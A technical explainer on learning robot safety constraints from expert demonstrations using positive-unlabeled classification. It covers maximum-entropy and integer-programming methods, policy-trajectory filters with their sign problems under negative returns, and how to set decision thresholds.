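# Learning safety constraints from safe demonstrations by positive-unlabeled classification

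## What it means to learn a safety constraint from safe behavior

In robotics and machine learning, an agent that learns constraints from demonstrations works out what it must avoid by studying an expert who already avoids it. For example, a robot arm may have to reach a target without passing close to or over some cups, though nobody has written that rule down. Its designers have a few recordings of an expert reaching the target safely and want to use them to infer which region of space is off limits.

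*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) opens with this cup task. Such a rule is hard to write by hand because the clearance a person wants can depend on whether an obstacle is glass or metal, its shape, how densely the obstacles stand, and the person's taste. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from driving. When a car merges onto a highway, a safe gap between cars is short in slow, dense traffic and long in bad weather. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward or, here, the constraint from an expert's behavior. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026)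 applies this idea to collision avoidance for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

Liu and colleagues show with a small example that folding the rule into the reward, as a penalty for going near the cups, can fail in a new setting. Suppose the shortest path to a goal earns 10 but runs through a state the expert avoids, and the expert's detour earns 9. Any penalty above 1 on that state, such as 1.5, reproduces the expert's choice. But in a place where the detour earns only 8, the shortcut still earns 8.5 after the penalty, so the agent takes it, whereas a hard prohibition would still keep the agent out of that state.

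### The formal problem

At each moment the agent is in a state $s$ (for the arm, the position of its tip) and takes an action $a$ (the velocity of the tip). A trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$ is the record of one attempt, and a policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action in each state. Every step earns a reward $r(s,a)$, which the designer knows. For reaching tasks a natural reward is minus the distance traveled, so the shortest path scores highest. The return of a trajectory adds up its rewards:

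$$r(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

What the designer does not know is the true constraint set $\mathcal{C}^*$, which contains every state-action pair that the expert's rule forbids. Members of $\mathcal{C}^*$ are infeasible and everything else is feasible. If the rule concerns only where the arm is, the action drops out and one can speak simply of infeasible states. The expert's task is then

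$$\max_{\pi} \; r(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (s_t, a_t) \notin \mathcal{C}^* \ \text{ for every } t.$$

A demonstration is a trajectory from an expert who solves this problem well. Constraint learning is the inverse problem of recovering $\mathcal{C}^*$ from the demonstrations and the reward. The methods covered here fit a constraint function $\zeta$, a neural network that gives each state a score between 0 and 1, and forbid the states whose score is at or below a threshold $d$.

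The formulation assumes that the constraint is the same at every time step and that each state is either feasible or infeasible, with no probabilities. It cannot express rules that depend on history, such as "do this before that." A single visit to $\mathcal{C}^*$ breaks the constraint, whereas softer versions of the problem allow some violations up to a budget. Rules the designer already knows, such as the arm's dynamics and its goal, apply to every trajectory from the start, so the method does not have to learn them.

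The most important assumption is that the reward is known. Without it, many different pairings of reward and constraint could produce the same demonstrations, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. An expert who swings wide of the cups may be obeying a rule, or may just like wide curves. Fixing the reward in advance rules out the second explanation, provided the designer has specified the reward correctly.

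### Why a higher return points to a violation

Suppose the expert's trajectory has the highest return of any feasible trajectory. Take another trajectory that has the same start and goal, respects the known dynamics and has a higher return. If all its states were feasible, the trajectory would be feasible too, which would contradict the assumption that the expert's return is the highest. So at least one of its states is infeasible. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) bases its method on this inference, and the later methods keep it in some form.

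*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates learning a constraint from safe behavior with a cartoon. Two bridges lead toward a goal, and the lower one is quicker. A lion sits on the lower bridge in the real world but not in the simulator where the agent trains. An agent that only maximizes reward crosses the lower bridge. An agent that has watched an expert take the slower bridge can conclude that something is wrong with the lower one, even though it has never encountered the lion.

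Real experts are imperfect, so a trajectory can earn a higher return than a demonstration and still be safe. Peng and Billard therefore assume that a demonstration falls short of the best feasible return by at most a known fraction $\delta$. For positive returns, this means $(1-\delta)\,r(\tau^*) \le r(\tau_{\text{demo}})$, where $\tau^*$ is the best feasible trajectory. A trajectory then counts as evidence of a constraint only if its return exceeds the demonstration's by more than this shortfall could explain.

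The inference shows that a trajectory is unsafe somewhere, but not which state is infeasible. A straight line to the target may start in free space, cross a cup and end in free space again, and its high return does not show which of these stretches is unsafe. Chou and colleagues work out how weak this information is. If a suspect path has five cells between its safe start and its safe end, it rules out only the hypotheses in which all five are safe, which are at most one in 32 of all possible unsafe sets. If the path differs from the demonstration at a single point, that point must be unsafe, which rules out half of the possible sets.

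### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Even if we knew exactly which states made a trajectory unsafe, more than one constraint would still fit the demonstrations. The most restrictive one forbids every state the expert did not visit. It is consistent with every demonstration and fully explains why the expert went nowhere else.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this candidate actually wins if likelihood is the only criterion and any set of state-action pairs may serve as the constraint. In their model the expert picks among the allowed trajectories with probability

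$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau' \text{ allowed}} e^{r(\tau')}.$$

Forbidding more trajectories shrinks $Z$, which makes each demonstration more probable. The fit keeps improving until only the demonstrated state-action pairs are allowed. A robot arm under that constraint could do little more than repeat the demonstrations.

Chou and colleagues counted the possible unsafe sets on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any data there are $2^{25}$, about 34 million. One demonstration leaves 262,144 of them, and four leave 256. The expert also passed up shorter paths, each of which must contain at least one unsafe cell. Adding that condition to the four demonstrations leaves 3 possible sets. The number falls no further because two cells remain in doubt, and no task on that grid has a shorter path that runs through just one of them.

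Most methods handle the ambiguity by favoring small constraints. Liu and colleagues draw an expert's detour and three different forbidden regions, all compatible with it. The region across the middle accounts for the extra steps, while the regions at the top and bottom make little difference to the route, so a method that selects the smallest sufficient explanation keeps the middle one. That preference comes from the method, and the demonstrations don't guarantee that the true rule is small. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead describes the whole set of cost functions that would explain the expert's behavior, without selecting one.

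There is also some doubt about what the fitted set represents. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, with theory and experiments, that these methods recover all the states from which failure is unavoidable, not only the failures themselves. For a fast car, these states include the stretch of road before a wall where braking can no longer prevent a crash. The expert avoids both that stretch and the wall, so the demonstrations cannot separate the two. The distinction matters little for the cups, because an arm that can stop almost at once has very few states where a failure is unavoidable but has not yet happened.

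### Positive-unlabeled learning

An ordinary two-class classifier trains on labeled examples of both classes, but constraint learning has labels for only one, because the expert never visits an infeasible state. This situation was already known in machine learning as positive-unlabeled learning, and *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) connected it to constraint learning.

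In positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, the training data consist of labeled examples of one class, the positives, and unlabeled examples that may belong to either class. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as a typical case. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Treating every unlabeled patient as healthy would teach the classifier to miss patients with undiagnosed diabetes.

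In constraint learning, "positive" means feasible. Every state in a demonstration is positive because the expert obeys the constraint. The unlabeled states come from a policy trained to maximize reward, which passes through both feasible and infeasible states on its way to the target. The classifier has to separate the feasible states from the infeasible ones, and once trained it serves as the constraint function $\zeta$.

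PU learning handles examples one at a time, whereas the higher-reward inference is about whole trajectories. Translating the problem into PU learning therefore means training the classifier without the guarantee that each suspect trajectory contains at least one infeasible state, unless the method restores that guarantee in another way.

PU learning also needs an assumption about how the labels arose or how the classes lie, since otherwise any unlabeled example could go either way. One family of methods assumes that the labeled examples are a random sample of all the positives. Bekker and Davis call this "selected completely at random", or SCAR: every positive example has the same probability $c$ of carrying a label, whatever its features $x$. It follows that

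$$\Pr(\text{labeled} \mid x) = c \, \Pr(\text{positive} \mid x).$$

A classifier trained only to tell labeled from unlabeled examples therefore already ranks them correctly by how likely they are to be positive, and only the scale of its scores needs correcting. For the arm, SCAR would require the expert and the policy to distribute their visits over free space similarly. This is doubtful because the expert leaves the straight line early to go around the cups, while the policy stays on it. The policy therefore visits the free stretch just before the cups often, and the expert rarely does.

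Two-step methods do not assume SCAR. They first pick out unlabeled examples so unlike every positive that they are almost certainly negative, then train an ordinary classifier on the positives and these reliable negatives. They assume separability, meaning that some function puts all positives on one side of a threshold and all negatives on the other. Peng and Billard note that this holds naturally for a deterministic constraint if the classifier is flexible enough to draw the boundary. Bekker and Davis also list smoothness, the assumption that nearby examples tend to belong to the same class. Smoothness matters more when a method uses distance to identify negatives. It is also easier to violate than separability, because a safe state that the expert had no reason to visit can be far from every demonstration.

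### From integer programs to neural constraints

Chou and colleagues started in 2018 from a known cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) and a known model of how the robot moves. For each demonstration they generated cheaper trajectories by hit-and-run sampling: start from one such trajectory, choose a random direction, move a random distance without leaving the set of cheaper trajectories, and repeat. They then divided the space into cells and gave each cell $z$ a variable $O(z)$, equal to 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if not. An integer program, a search over whole-number assignments, looked for values with

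$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

The method can also test cells one at a time to find those that are unsafe in every consistent solution. But it offers no principled way to choose among these solutions. The user can supply a scoring function, such as a preference for smooth shapes, but has to choose it themselves.

Scobee and Sastry rank candidate constraints by the total probability of the trajectories each one removes, considering only constraints that remove no demonstration. Their algorithm adds one state, action or feature at a time and stops when another addition would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behavior. This stopping rule keeps it from forbidding everything the demonstrations didn't visit. They tested it on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor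 divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three others. It can learn from experts who are only roughly optimal, but it needs a finite list of states and a known model of the transitions between them.

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements by replacing the list of states with a neural network and the known model with trajectories sampled from a policy in a simulator. Later papers call the method maximum entropy constraint learning, or MECL. It handles continuous, high-dimensional states, including those of a simulated ant robot with 113 state dimensions, and its objective includes a term that favors forbidding as little as possible. However, the constraint in those high-dimensional tests was a simple flat boundary at $x=-3$. Peng and Billard found that MECL did relatively poorly on curved boundaries.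 This is partly because its loss pushes down the score of every state the policy visits, even a state that a demonstration also visits. Chou and coauthors had meanwhile extended integer programming and related methods to continuous spaces, but those extensions either describe the forbidden region with boxes or require a differentiable model of the robot and its surroundings.

The July 2024 PU formulation needs only a simulator, not boxes or such a model. Peng and Billard treat the policy's states as unlabeled, rely on the SCAR assumption, and correct the classifier by lowering its decision threshold. Their second method, PUCL, published in August 2024, drops that assumption and uses the two-step approach. It selects the states to treat as infeasible by their distance from the demonstrations, so the user has to set a distance threshold.

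## Preparing the demonstrations and the higher-reward trajectories

Before either PU method can fit a constraint, the designer has to check that the task and the demonstrations suit the method, and the method has to filter the policy's trajectories. It applies the same filter every round, even though the policy changes as the constraint improves.

### Conditions to check first

The designer has to know the reward, and the reward must not already punish violations. If it subtracts points for passing near a cup, for example, the policy already steers around the cups, no trajectory across them earns more than the demonstration, and the method learns no constraint. A wrong reward can instead make the method treat safe states as possibly unsafe. If the expert was saving time but the designer assumes the goal was a short path, a short but slow route earns more than the demonstration without breaking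 any rule. Recent work mostly still assumes a known reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the problem with one, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* treats an unknown reward only in an appendix.

The demonstrations have to be feasible. If the expert enters the edge of the forbidden zone around a cup even once, the classifier learns that this spot is safe, and no later step removes the label. The recording rate also matters. In two of the tests by Chou and colleagues, straight lines between consecutive points of some demonstrations crossed the unsafe region, although every recorded point was safe.

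The demonstrations also have to be close to optimal, or safe shortcuts will look like violations. Peng and Billard took the demonstrations for their 2D and 3D reaching tasks from a reinforcement learning agent that they trained with full knowledge of the true constraint, but demonstrations from human experts may not be close to optimal.

The constraint has to stay the same over time. Suppose a robot is allowed to drive through a gate only in the afternoon, and one demonstration shows it doing so. A classifier whose only input is the robot's position will then treat the gate as safe in the morning too.

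Finally, the policy finds forbidden shortcuts by taking them, so it must be trained where violations do no harm. A real arm would knock over the cups. A simulator avoids this harm, but it must let the arm pass through the forbidden region. If the simulated cups are solid and stop the arm, no trajectory through them reaches the target, and the method can learn only about the clearance around them. The 2026 work on counterfactual trajectories avoids unsafe runs by generating the shortcuts from a learned model of the robot.

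### Rules that depend on history

Some rules depend on the order of events. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) studied a point robot that must always avoid red regions and must avoid blue ones until it has reached a green one. If an expert crosses a blue region after visiting green, the positions along that crossing are labeled feasible. A reward-maximizing policy that crosses the blue region before reaching green visits the same positions but breaks the rule. No function of position alone can distinguish these visits, however flexible the network is.

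Their method searches for a formula in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A genetic algorithm builds candidate formulas and favors those that every demonstration satisfies and many policy trajectories violate. The method then trains a new policy under the best formula and repeats the search. For this training, it adds a record of how much of the formula the robot has already fulfilled to the robot's state. For the rule above, a yes-or-no flag for "has reached green" would be enough. The rule then depends only on the current state, so a designer who already knows which past event matters can add the flag by hand.

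Cho and colleagues compared ILCL with three methods that learn constraints on single state-action pairs and two that imitate the expert through a hierarchy of skills. In new environments, every competing method broke the rule in more than 85% of episodes, except one imitation method on a wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. Cho and colleagues did not test the PU methods, which also judge one state-action pair at a time and would face the same difficulty.

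ILCL also had violations in 63.3% of episodes when a gripper had to insert a peg into holes at new angles. A single bad step makes the whole episode count as a violation, so these figures are higher than a per-step unsafe rate would be. Some of the violations came from the policy rather than the formula. In one test of the red, green and blue rule, ILCL recovered a formula close to the true one, and only 1.3% of the trajectories that obeyed it broke the true rule.

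### Choosing the input features

The constraint function does not have to take the full state and action as input. Peng and Billard let the designer choose a feature function $\psi(s,a)$, and the classifier sees only its output:

$$\bar{s} = \psi(s,a), \qquad \zeta(\bar{s}) \in [0,1].$$

For the cups, $\psi(s,a)=s$ keeps the position of the arm's tip and drops its velocity. For a speed limit, $\psi(s,a)=a$ keeps the velocity and drops the position. In one task, the arm could move at up to 0.58 m/s along each axis, but an imagined user wanted at most 0.48 m/s along $x$ and 0.19 m/s along $z$. The classifier received only velocities, and the designer supplied the obstacles as a known constraint.

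Leaving a variable out of $\psi$ means assuming that it doesn't affect feasibility. Consider the rule "move slowly within 10 cm of a cup." An expert who obeys it passes near the cups slowly, so a position-only classifier labels those positions feasible and lets the arm move through them at any speed. The expert also moves fast elsewhere, so a velocity-only classifier labels high speed feasible everywhere. Without both inputs, the two classes overlap, which violates the separability assumption.

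Keeping every state dimension also makes the constraint harder to learn, because demonstrations cover only a few combinations of position and velocity. A safe position paired with a safe speed may still look unlike anything the expert did. In a test with a simulated two-legged cheetah, Peng and Billard gave the classifier all 18 state dimensions, although the true rule only forbade $x \le -3$. The network had to learn from 30 demonstrations that the other 17 dimensions were irrelevant.

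A well-chosen feature can make it possible to learn a lot from one demonstration. Chou and colleagues considered a wheeled robot on hilly ground that slips where the slope is 0.05 or more. They used the slope as the only feature and divided it into steps of 0.005. They recovered the limit exactly from a single safe trajectory, because a safe crossing of a given slope in one place is evidence about that slope everywhere. With position as the feature, the robot would have learned about only a small part of the map. The result relied on an elevation map and on knowing in advance that slope was the relevant feature.

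### Filtering the policy's trajectories

Peng and Billard start the policy from the same point as each demonstration, because returns from different starting points are not comparable. They also discard trajectories that break a known constraint, such as the requirement to reach the goal. This check is essential when the reward is negative path length, because an arm that moves 20 cm and stops has a return of −0.20, higher than the −1.00 of a demonstration that travels the full meter.

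The policy filter then compares returns. If returns are positive, the earlier assumption that $(1-\delta)\,r(\tau^*) \le r(\tau_{\text{demo}})$ puts a ceiling on what any feasible trajectory can earn:

$$r(\tau^*) \le \frac{r(\tau_{\text{demo}})}{1-\delta}.$$

Since $\tau^*$ is the best feasible trajectory, any $\tau$ with

$$r(\tau) > \frac{r(\tau_{\text{demo}})}{1-\delta}$$

earns more than every feasible trajectory and must enter the forbidden region somewhere. With a demonstration worth 97 and $\delta = 0.03$, the cutoff is 100. A trajectory worth 99 beats the demonstration but might be the feasible optimum, so it proves nothing.

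The filter, which MECL lacks, also protects the constraint from bad policies. To save time, the method trains the policy for only a limited number of steps per round, and Peng and Billard noticed in their July 2024 work that this occasionally produces a very poor one. Its trajectories enter regions unrelated to the constraint, and learning from them yields a constraint that forbids too much, which makes the next policy even worse.

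Choosing $\delta$ is difficult when the demonstrations come from people. A small value lets safe shortcuts through the filter, while a large one leaves few trajectories to learn from. In an experiment where people steered a simulated car around a box, Chou and colleagues replaced the hard cutoff with a probability that each trajectory was unsafe. For a demonstration with cost $c$, this probability was 1 for trajectories with cost below $0.9c$ and fell linearly to 0 at $c$. The recovered region had the highest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some of the labels would be wrong.

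In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) kept only trajectories below $0.9c$ when a person guided a robot arm in virtual reality. They also let the integer program ignore some suspect trajectories if it could not satisfy them all. With few demonstrations, the method still marked too much as unsafe, partly because nobody knew exactly how far from optimal the person's demonstrations were.

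### When returns are negative

The derivation above fails for the reaching tasks, where the reward is minus the distance traveled. Take a demonstration 1.00 m long, set $\delta = 0.03$, and ignore discounting so that a path of length $L$ has a return of exactly $-L$. The assumption then reads

$$-(1-\delta)\,L^* \le -L_{\text{demo}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_{\text{demo}} \le 0.97\,L^*,$$

where $L^*$ is the length of the shortest feasible path. It requires the demonstration to be 3% shorter than the shortest feasible path, which is impossible for a feasible demonstration.

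What a designer presumably means is that the demonstration is at most 3% longer than the shortest feasible path, so $L_{\text{demo}} \le 1.03\,L^*$. It follows that

$$L^* \ge \frac{1.00}{1.03} \approx 0.971 \text{ m}.$$

Every path shorter than 0.971 m is therefore shorter than any feasible path, so it must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues give the same cutoff, $c/(1+\delta)$. They use costs, which are positive here, so the sign problem does not arise.

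The final PUCL paper, however, prints the filter as $(1-\delta)\,r(\tau) \ge r(\tau_{\text{demo}})$. For path lengths this becomes $0.97\,L \le 1.00$, which admits paths up to about 1.031 m long. The demonstration itself would pass, and so would slightly longer safe paths.

The first version of the paper, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning (PUCL) for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions* (Peng and Billard, 2024), uses a different inequality, $r(\tau) \ge (1-\delta)\,r(\tau_{\text{demo}})$. This admits paths up to 0.970 m, just inside the sound cutoff. But when returns are positive, it would wrongly accept trajectories with returns 3% lower than the demonstration's. The July 2024 method uses a separate margin $\alpha$, and its filter also loosens when returns are negative. The table applies each rule with a margin of 0.03.

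| Filter | Keeps returns, if the demonstration earns 1.00 | Keeps path lengths, if the demonstration is 1.00 m |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cutoff | above 1.031 | below 0.971 m |
| July 2024: $r(\tau) \ge (1+\alpha)\,r(\tau_{\text{demo}})$ | 1.030 or more | 1.030 m or less |
| PUCL, first version: $r(\tau) \ge (1-\delta)\,r(\tau_{\text{demo}})$ | 0.970 or more | 0.970 m or less |
| PUCL, final version: $(1-\delta)\,r(\tau) \ge r(\tau_{\text{demo}})$ | 1.031 or more | 1.031 m or less |

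Paths that differ in length by six centimeters can follow routes that are much farther apart. If the demonstration is a straight line through open space, a 1.031 m path between the same endpoints can bow out by about 12.5 cm at the middle. In the 3D reaching task, PUCL treats filtered states more than 0.03 from the demonstrations as infeasible, which is 3 cm if positions are in meters. A clumsy but safe policy trajectory could therefore pass the filter as printed and add safe states to the infeasible examples.

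These figures are calculated from the printed formulas, so they do not show which rule the released code applies or whether the problem harmed the published results. The problem disappears when the margin $\delta$ is zero, as it was in the 2D reaching task and in the July 2024 obstacle task, whose reward is likewise a negative distance. With the listed settings, it affects the 3D reaching task, where $\delta$ was 0.03.

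Adding a constant to make all returns positive would not be a good repair. With a bonus of 10 for reaching the target, the same demonstration earns 9.00, and the final version's filter asks for at least $9.00/0.97 \approx 9.28$. Only paths shorter than about 0.72 m would qualify, because 3% now refers to a much larger number. It is safer to state the expert's possible shortfall directly, as an amount $\varepsilon$ in the units of the reward, and keep a trajectory if

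$$r(\tau) > r(\tau_{\text{demo}}) + \varepsilon.$$

This works for returns of either sign. For the example, $\varepsilon = 0.029$ m reproduces the sound cutoff of 0.971 m.

### Which infeasible states demonstrations can reveal

Even with a correct filter, some infeasible states cannot be detected from the data. A state can be suspected of being infeasible only if it lies on a trajectory that the robot's dynamics allow and that has a higher reward than some demonstration. In 2018, Chou and colleagues worked out how much can be proved from such trajectories.

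To prove that a state on a suspect trajectory is unsafe, one must know that all the others are safe, including those just before and after it. If the robot moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, the unsafe state must therefore lie within $\Delta x$ of the forbidden region's boundary. For an arm that moves up to 2 cm per step, only the outer 2 cm of the region can be proved unsafe, however many demonstrations there are. As the steps get shorter, this layer shrinks to the boundary. Proving the outer layer unsafe is still useful, because the arm cannot reach the middle without crossing it.

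Knowing the shape of the unsafe region allows stronger conclusions. If the designer knows that the region is a single box aligned with the axes, two unsafe points are enough to prove that the whole box they span is unsafe. But when Chou and colleagues modeled a U-shaped region as a union of boxes in 2019, some parts of the U still could not be proved unsafe.

The robot's dynamics also limit the evidence. If only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal in the available time, there is no alternative trajectory to compare with the demonstration. In the 2018 tests with a car that could not turn sharply, the method learned less about the bottom of the forbidden region because that part was hard to drive through from most of the starts to their goals.

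The reward can hide an obstacle completely. Suppose the arm's target is 1 m away in a straight line, and the forbidden zone around a vase begins 35 cm to the side of that line. The expert goes straight. Any path that touches the zone is at least

$$2\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 1.22 \text{ m}$$

long, so no cheaper path crosses it. The demonstration would be the same if the vase were not there. A new task can expose this vase, for example one with the start and the target on opposite sides of it.

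No choice of start and target will reveal some other constraints. Suppose the arm must stay out of a strip along the straight edge of a table. The straight line between any two points outside the strip also stays outside it. If the reward favors shorter paths, the expert never has to detour, so no number of reaching demonstrations will reveal the strip. The same holds whenever the safe region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

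A different reward can reveal such a boundary. In one of the July 2024 tasks, Peng and Billard rewarded a point robot for running around a circle of radius 10 while walls at $x = \pm 6$ confined it to a strip. Although the strip is convex, a robot that ignores the walls can follow more of the circle and collect more reward than the expert, so its trajectories are evidence of the walls.

A speed limit raises a similar difficulty, because a slow arm can follow the same path as a fast one. Peng and Billard modified the 3D reaching task to create their velocity task. If path length remained the reward, fast trajectories could at best tie with the best slow ones. The filter as printed would still keep them, since it accepts ties and even slightly longer paths. The method could then pick out the high speeds because they differ from the demonstrated ones, but the higher-reward argument would not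 show that they were forbidden.

A designer can make the demonstrations more informative by choosing starts and goals whose shortcuts cross the places in doubt. Chou and colleagues chose their 2019 demonstrations this way, and for the U-shaped region they needed more demonstrations when they picked them at random. Their method can also mark a state as "unsure" when some constraints consistent with the data allow it and others forbid it. A neural constraint function instead gives every state a score, including states about which the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories contain no evidence.

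## Fitting the constraint by shifting a classifier's threshold

After the policy filter, there is a set $\mathcal{D}$ of feasible states from the demonstrations and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of unlabeled states from the higher-reward trajectories. Peng and Billard's July 2024 method trains a network to tell the two sets apart as though every state in $\mathcal{P}$ were infeasible. It then compensates for that false assumption by lowering the score at which it forbids a state.

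### From a classifier to a constraint

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}} \log \zeta(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{P}} \log\bigl(1-\zeta(s)\bigr),$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of states in the two sets. The first term shrinks as demonstrated states score closer to 1, and the second shrinks as policy states score closer to 0. Dividing each sum by its own count gives both sets equal weight, even if the policy supplied far more states than the expert.

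An ordinary classifier would forbid every state that scores 0.5 or less. That is too strict here, because training also lowers the scores of the feasible states in $\mathcal{P}$. The correction comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Here a state is "labeled" if it comes from a demonstration, and the label frequency $f$ is the share of feasible states that carry a label (the constant $c$ in the general PU formula). The SCAR relation then reads

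$$\Pr(\text{labeled} \mid s) = f \,\Pr(\text{feasible} \mid s).$$

A state is more likely feasible than not when $\Pr(\text{feasible} \mid s) > 0.5$, or equivalently when $\Pr(\text{labeled} \mid s) > 0.5f$. The network's score estimates $\Pr(\text{labeled} \mid s)$, so Peng and Billard leave the network unchanged and set the decision threshold to $d = 0.5f$.

The rule works well when its assumption holds. Elkan and Noto tested it on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, with labels on a fifth of the positives. They estimated the label frequency at 0.193, close to the true 0.2. Where points of both classes were common, the corrected boundary nearly matched that of a classifier trained with all the labels.

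For a robot, SCAR requires the expert and the policy to visit feasible states in similar proportions. Peng and Billard illustrate this with the robot that runs around a circle between two walls, where the expert and the policy visit similar places inside the walls. The arm among the cups meets the requirement less well, because the policy goes straight where the expert turns aside. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) calls this kind of mismatch positive covariate shift, in which the rule that separates the classes is the same in both samples but the labeled positives come from a different distribution.

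### The score as a ratio of visits

The score also has a meaning that doesn't depend on SCAR. Let $p_D(s)$ be the density of the expert's visits at state $s$, and $p_P(s)$ the density of the policy's visits on the trajectories that passed the filter. The state's contribution to the loss is then

$$-p_D(s)\log\zeta(s) - p_P(s)\log\bigl(1-\zeta(s)\bigr).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\zeta(s)$ to zero gives the ideal score

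$$\zeta^*(s) = \frac{p_D(s)}{p_D(s)+p_P(s)}.$$

The method forbids a state when this is at most $d$, or equivalently when

$$p_D(s) \le \frac{d}{1-d}\; p_P(s).$$

A threshold of 0.5 forbids every state that the expert visits no more often than the policy does. A threshold of 0.3 forbids states that the expert visits at most 0.43 times as often as the policy, and a threshold of 0.2 lowers that ratio to 0.25. Peng and Billard used 0.2 for the circle and obstacle tasks and 0.3 for the ant robot.

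"Often" here refers to shares of the expert's and the policy's own visits, not to raw counts, which is why the separate averages in the loss matter. If the loss averaged over all the states together and the policy had supplied four times as many as the expert, a state with equal shares would score 0.2 instead of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.2 would forbid it.

An invented example with three places around the cups shows what can go wrong.

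| Place | Truly feasible? | Expert's visits | Policy's visits | Ideal score | Forbidden at $d=0.2$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space, including the detour | yes | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | no |
| Just in front of the cups | yes | 10% | 50% | 0.17 | yes |
| Over the cups | no | 0% | 20% | 0 | yes |

The method forbids the stretch in front of the cups even though the expert went there safely. If 20% of the expert's visits had been there, the score would have been 0.29. A threshold of 0.2 would then have permitted the stretch, while 0.3 and 0.5 would still have forbidden it. Lowering the threshold tolerates a moderate mismatch between expert and policy but not a large one. If the policy visits a safe state that the expert never visits, the ideal score is 0, and every positive threshold forbids that state.

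An infeasible state that the policy visits also has an ideal score of 0, so a lower positive threshold would still exclude it if the scores were ideal. But a real network's score changes gradually between the demonstrated states and the states over the cups, so lowering the threshold moves the boundary toward the cups and can classify the edge of the forbidden region as safe. The loss does not directly constrain the score in places that neither the expert nor the policy visits, so the score there depends on how the network extrapolates.

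A middling score can therefore arise because both the expert and the policy visited the state, which is good evidence that it is safe, or only because the network interpolated between a safe state and an unsafe one. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) warns about the second case in methods that judge whole trajectories. If a trajectory earns a high reward through states that score near 0.5, the agent may treat it as promising even though some of those states are unsafe. The paper's own algorithm also scores states by how much they resemble the demonstrated ones. It then discourages the agent from valuing actions in unfamiliar states more highly than the expert's action in the closest demonstrated state. The shifted classifier has no such safeguard. With $d = 0.2$, a state that scores 0.3 carries no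 penalty, whatever the reason for its score.

### Setting the label frequency

The data can't determine $f$ without a further assumption. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that many missing labels could mean either that positives are rare or that few positives were labeled.

Peng and Billard suggest two ways to set $f$. One uses the network's highest score on any demonstrated state:

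$$f = \max_{s \in \mathcal{D}} \zeta(s).$$

The reasoning is that if a state is certainly feasible, $\Pr(\text{labeled} \mid s) = f$, so its score should equal $f$. Elkan and Noto also considered this estimate but preferred the average score of labeled examples held out from training, because the maximum depends on a single example and so varies more. Both estimates require the network's scores to be accurate probabilities.

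In the three-place example, the maximum is 0.75 and the average over the expert's visits is 0.69. The resulting thresholds, about 0.38 and 0.35, both forbid the safe stretch in front of the cups. The maximum works even worse if the network can distinguish the detour from the rest of open space, because only the expert takes the detour and so states on it score close to 1. Then $f$ is near 1 and $d$ is near 0.5, which removes almost all of the correction.

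The other way is to treat $f$ as a belief and tune it. A high value means assuming that the expert has already shown most of what is feasible, so the places the expert left out are mostly forbidden. Peng and Billard did this in their experiments, using thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, which correspond to label frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6.

The first of these values is impossible if one takes the definition literally. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the policy's states that are feasible. For two separately collected samples with equal weight, a formula from Bekker and Davis gives

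$$f = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}.$$

Since $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, $f$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and the threshold $0.5f$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a policy with two-thirds of its states feasible. A threshold of 0.2 would require $\alpha = 1.5$, which is outside its range.

If SCAR held exactly, every feasible state would score $f$, and every infeasible state the policy visits would score 0. The ordinary threshold of 0.5 would then separate them, as long as the policy visited some infeasible states. Bekker and Davis describe a form of logistic regression that balances the two sets in the same way, and they note that it should in principle put positives above 0.5 and negatives below. So the lower threshold is useful mainly when SCAR fails or the network fits imperfectly, and the derivation from SCAR doesn't determine how low it should be in those cases. The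 threshold of 0.2 is better understood as a tolerance that lets the policy visit a safe state almost four times as often as the expert before the method forbids that state.

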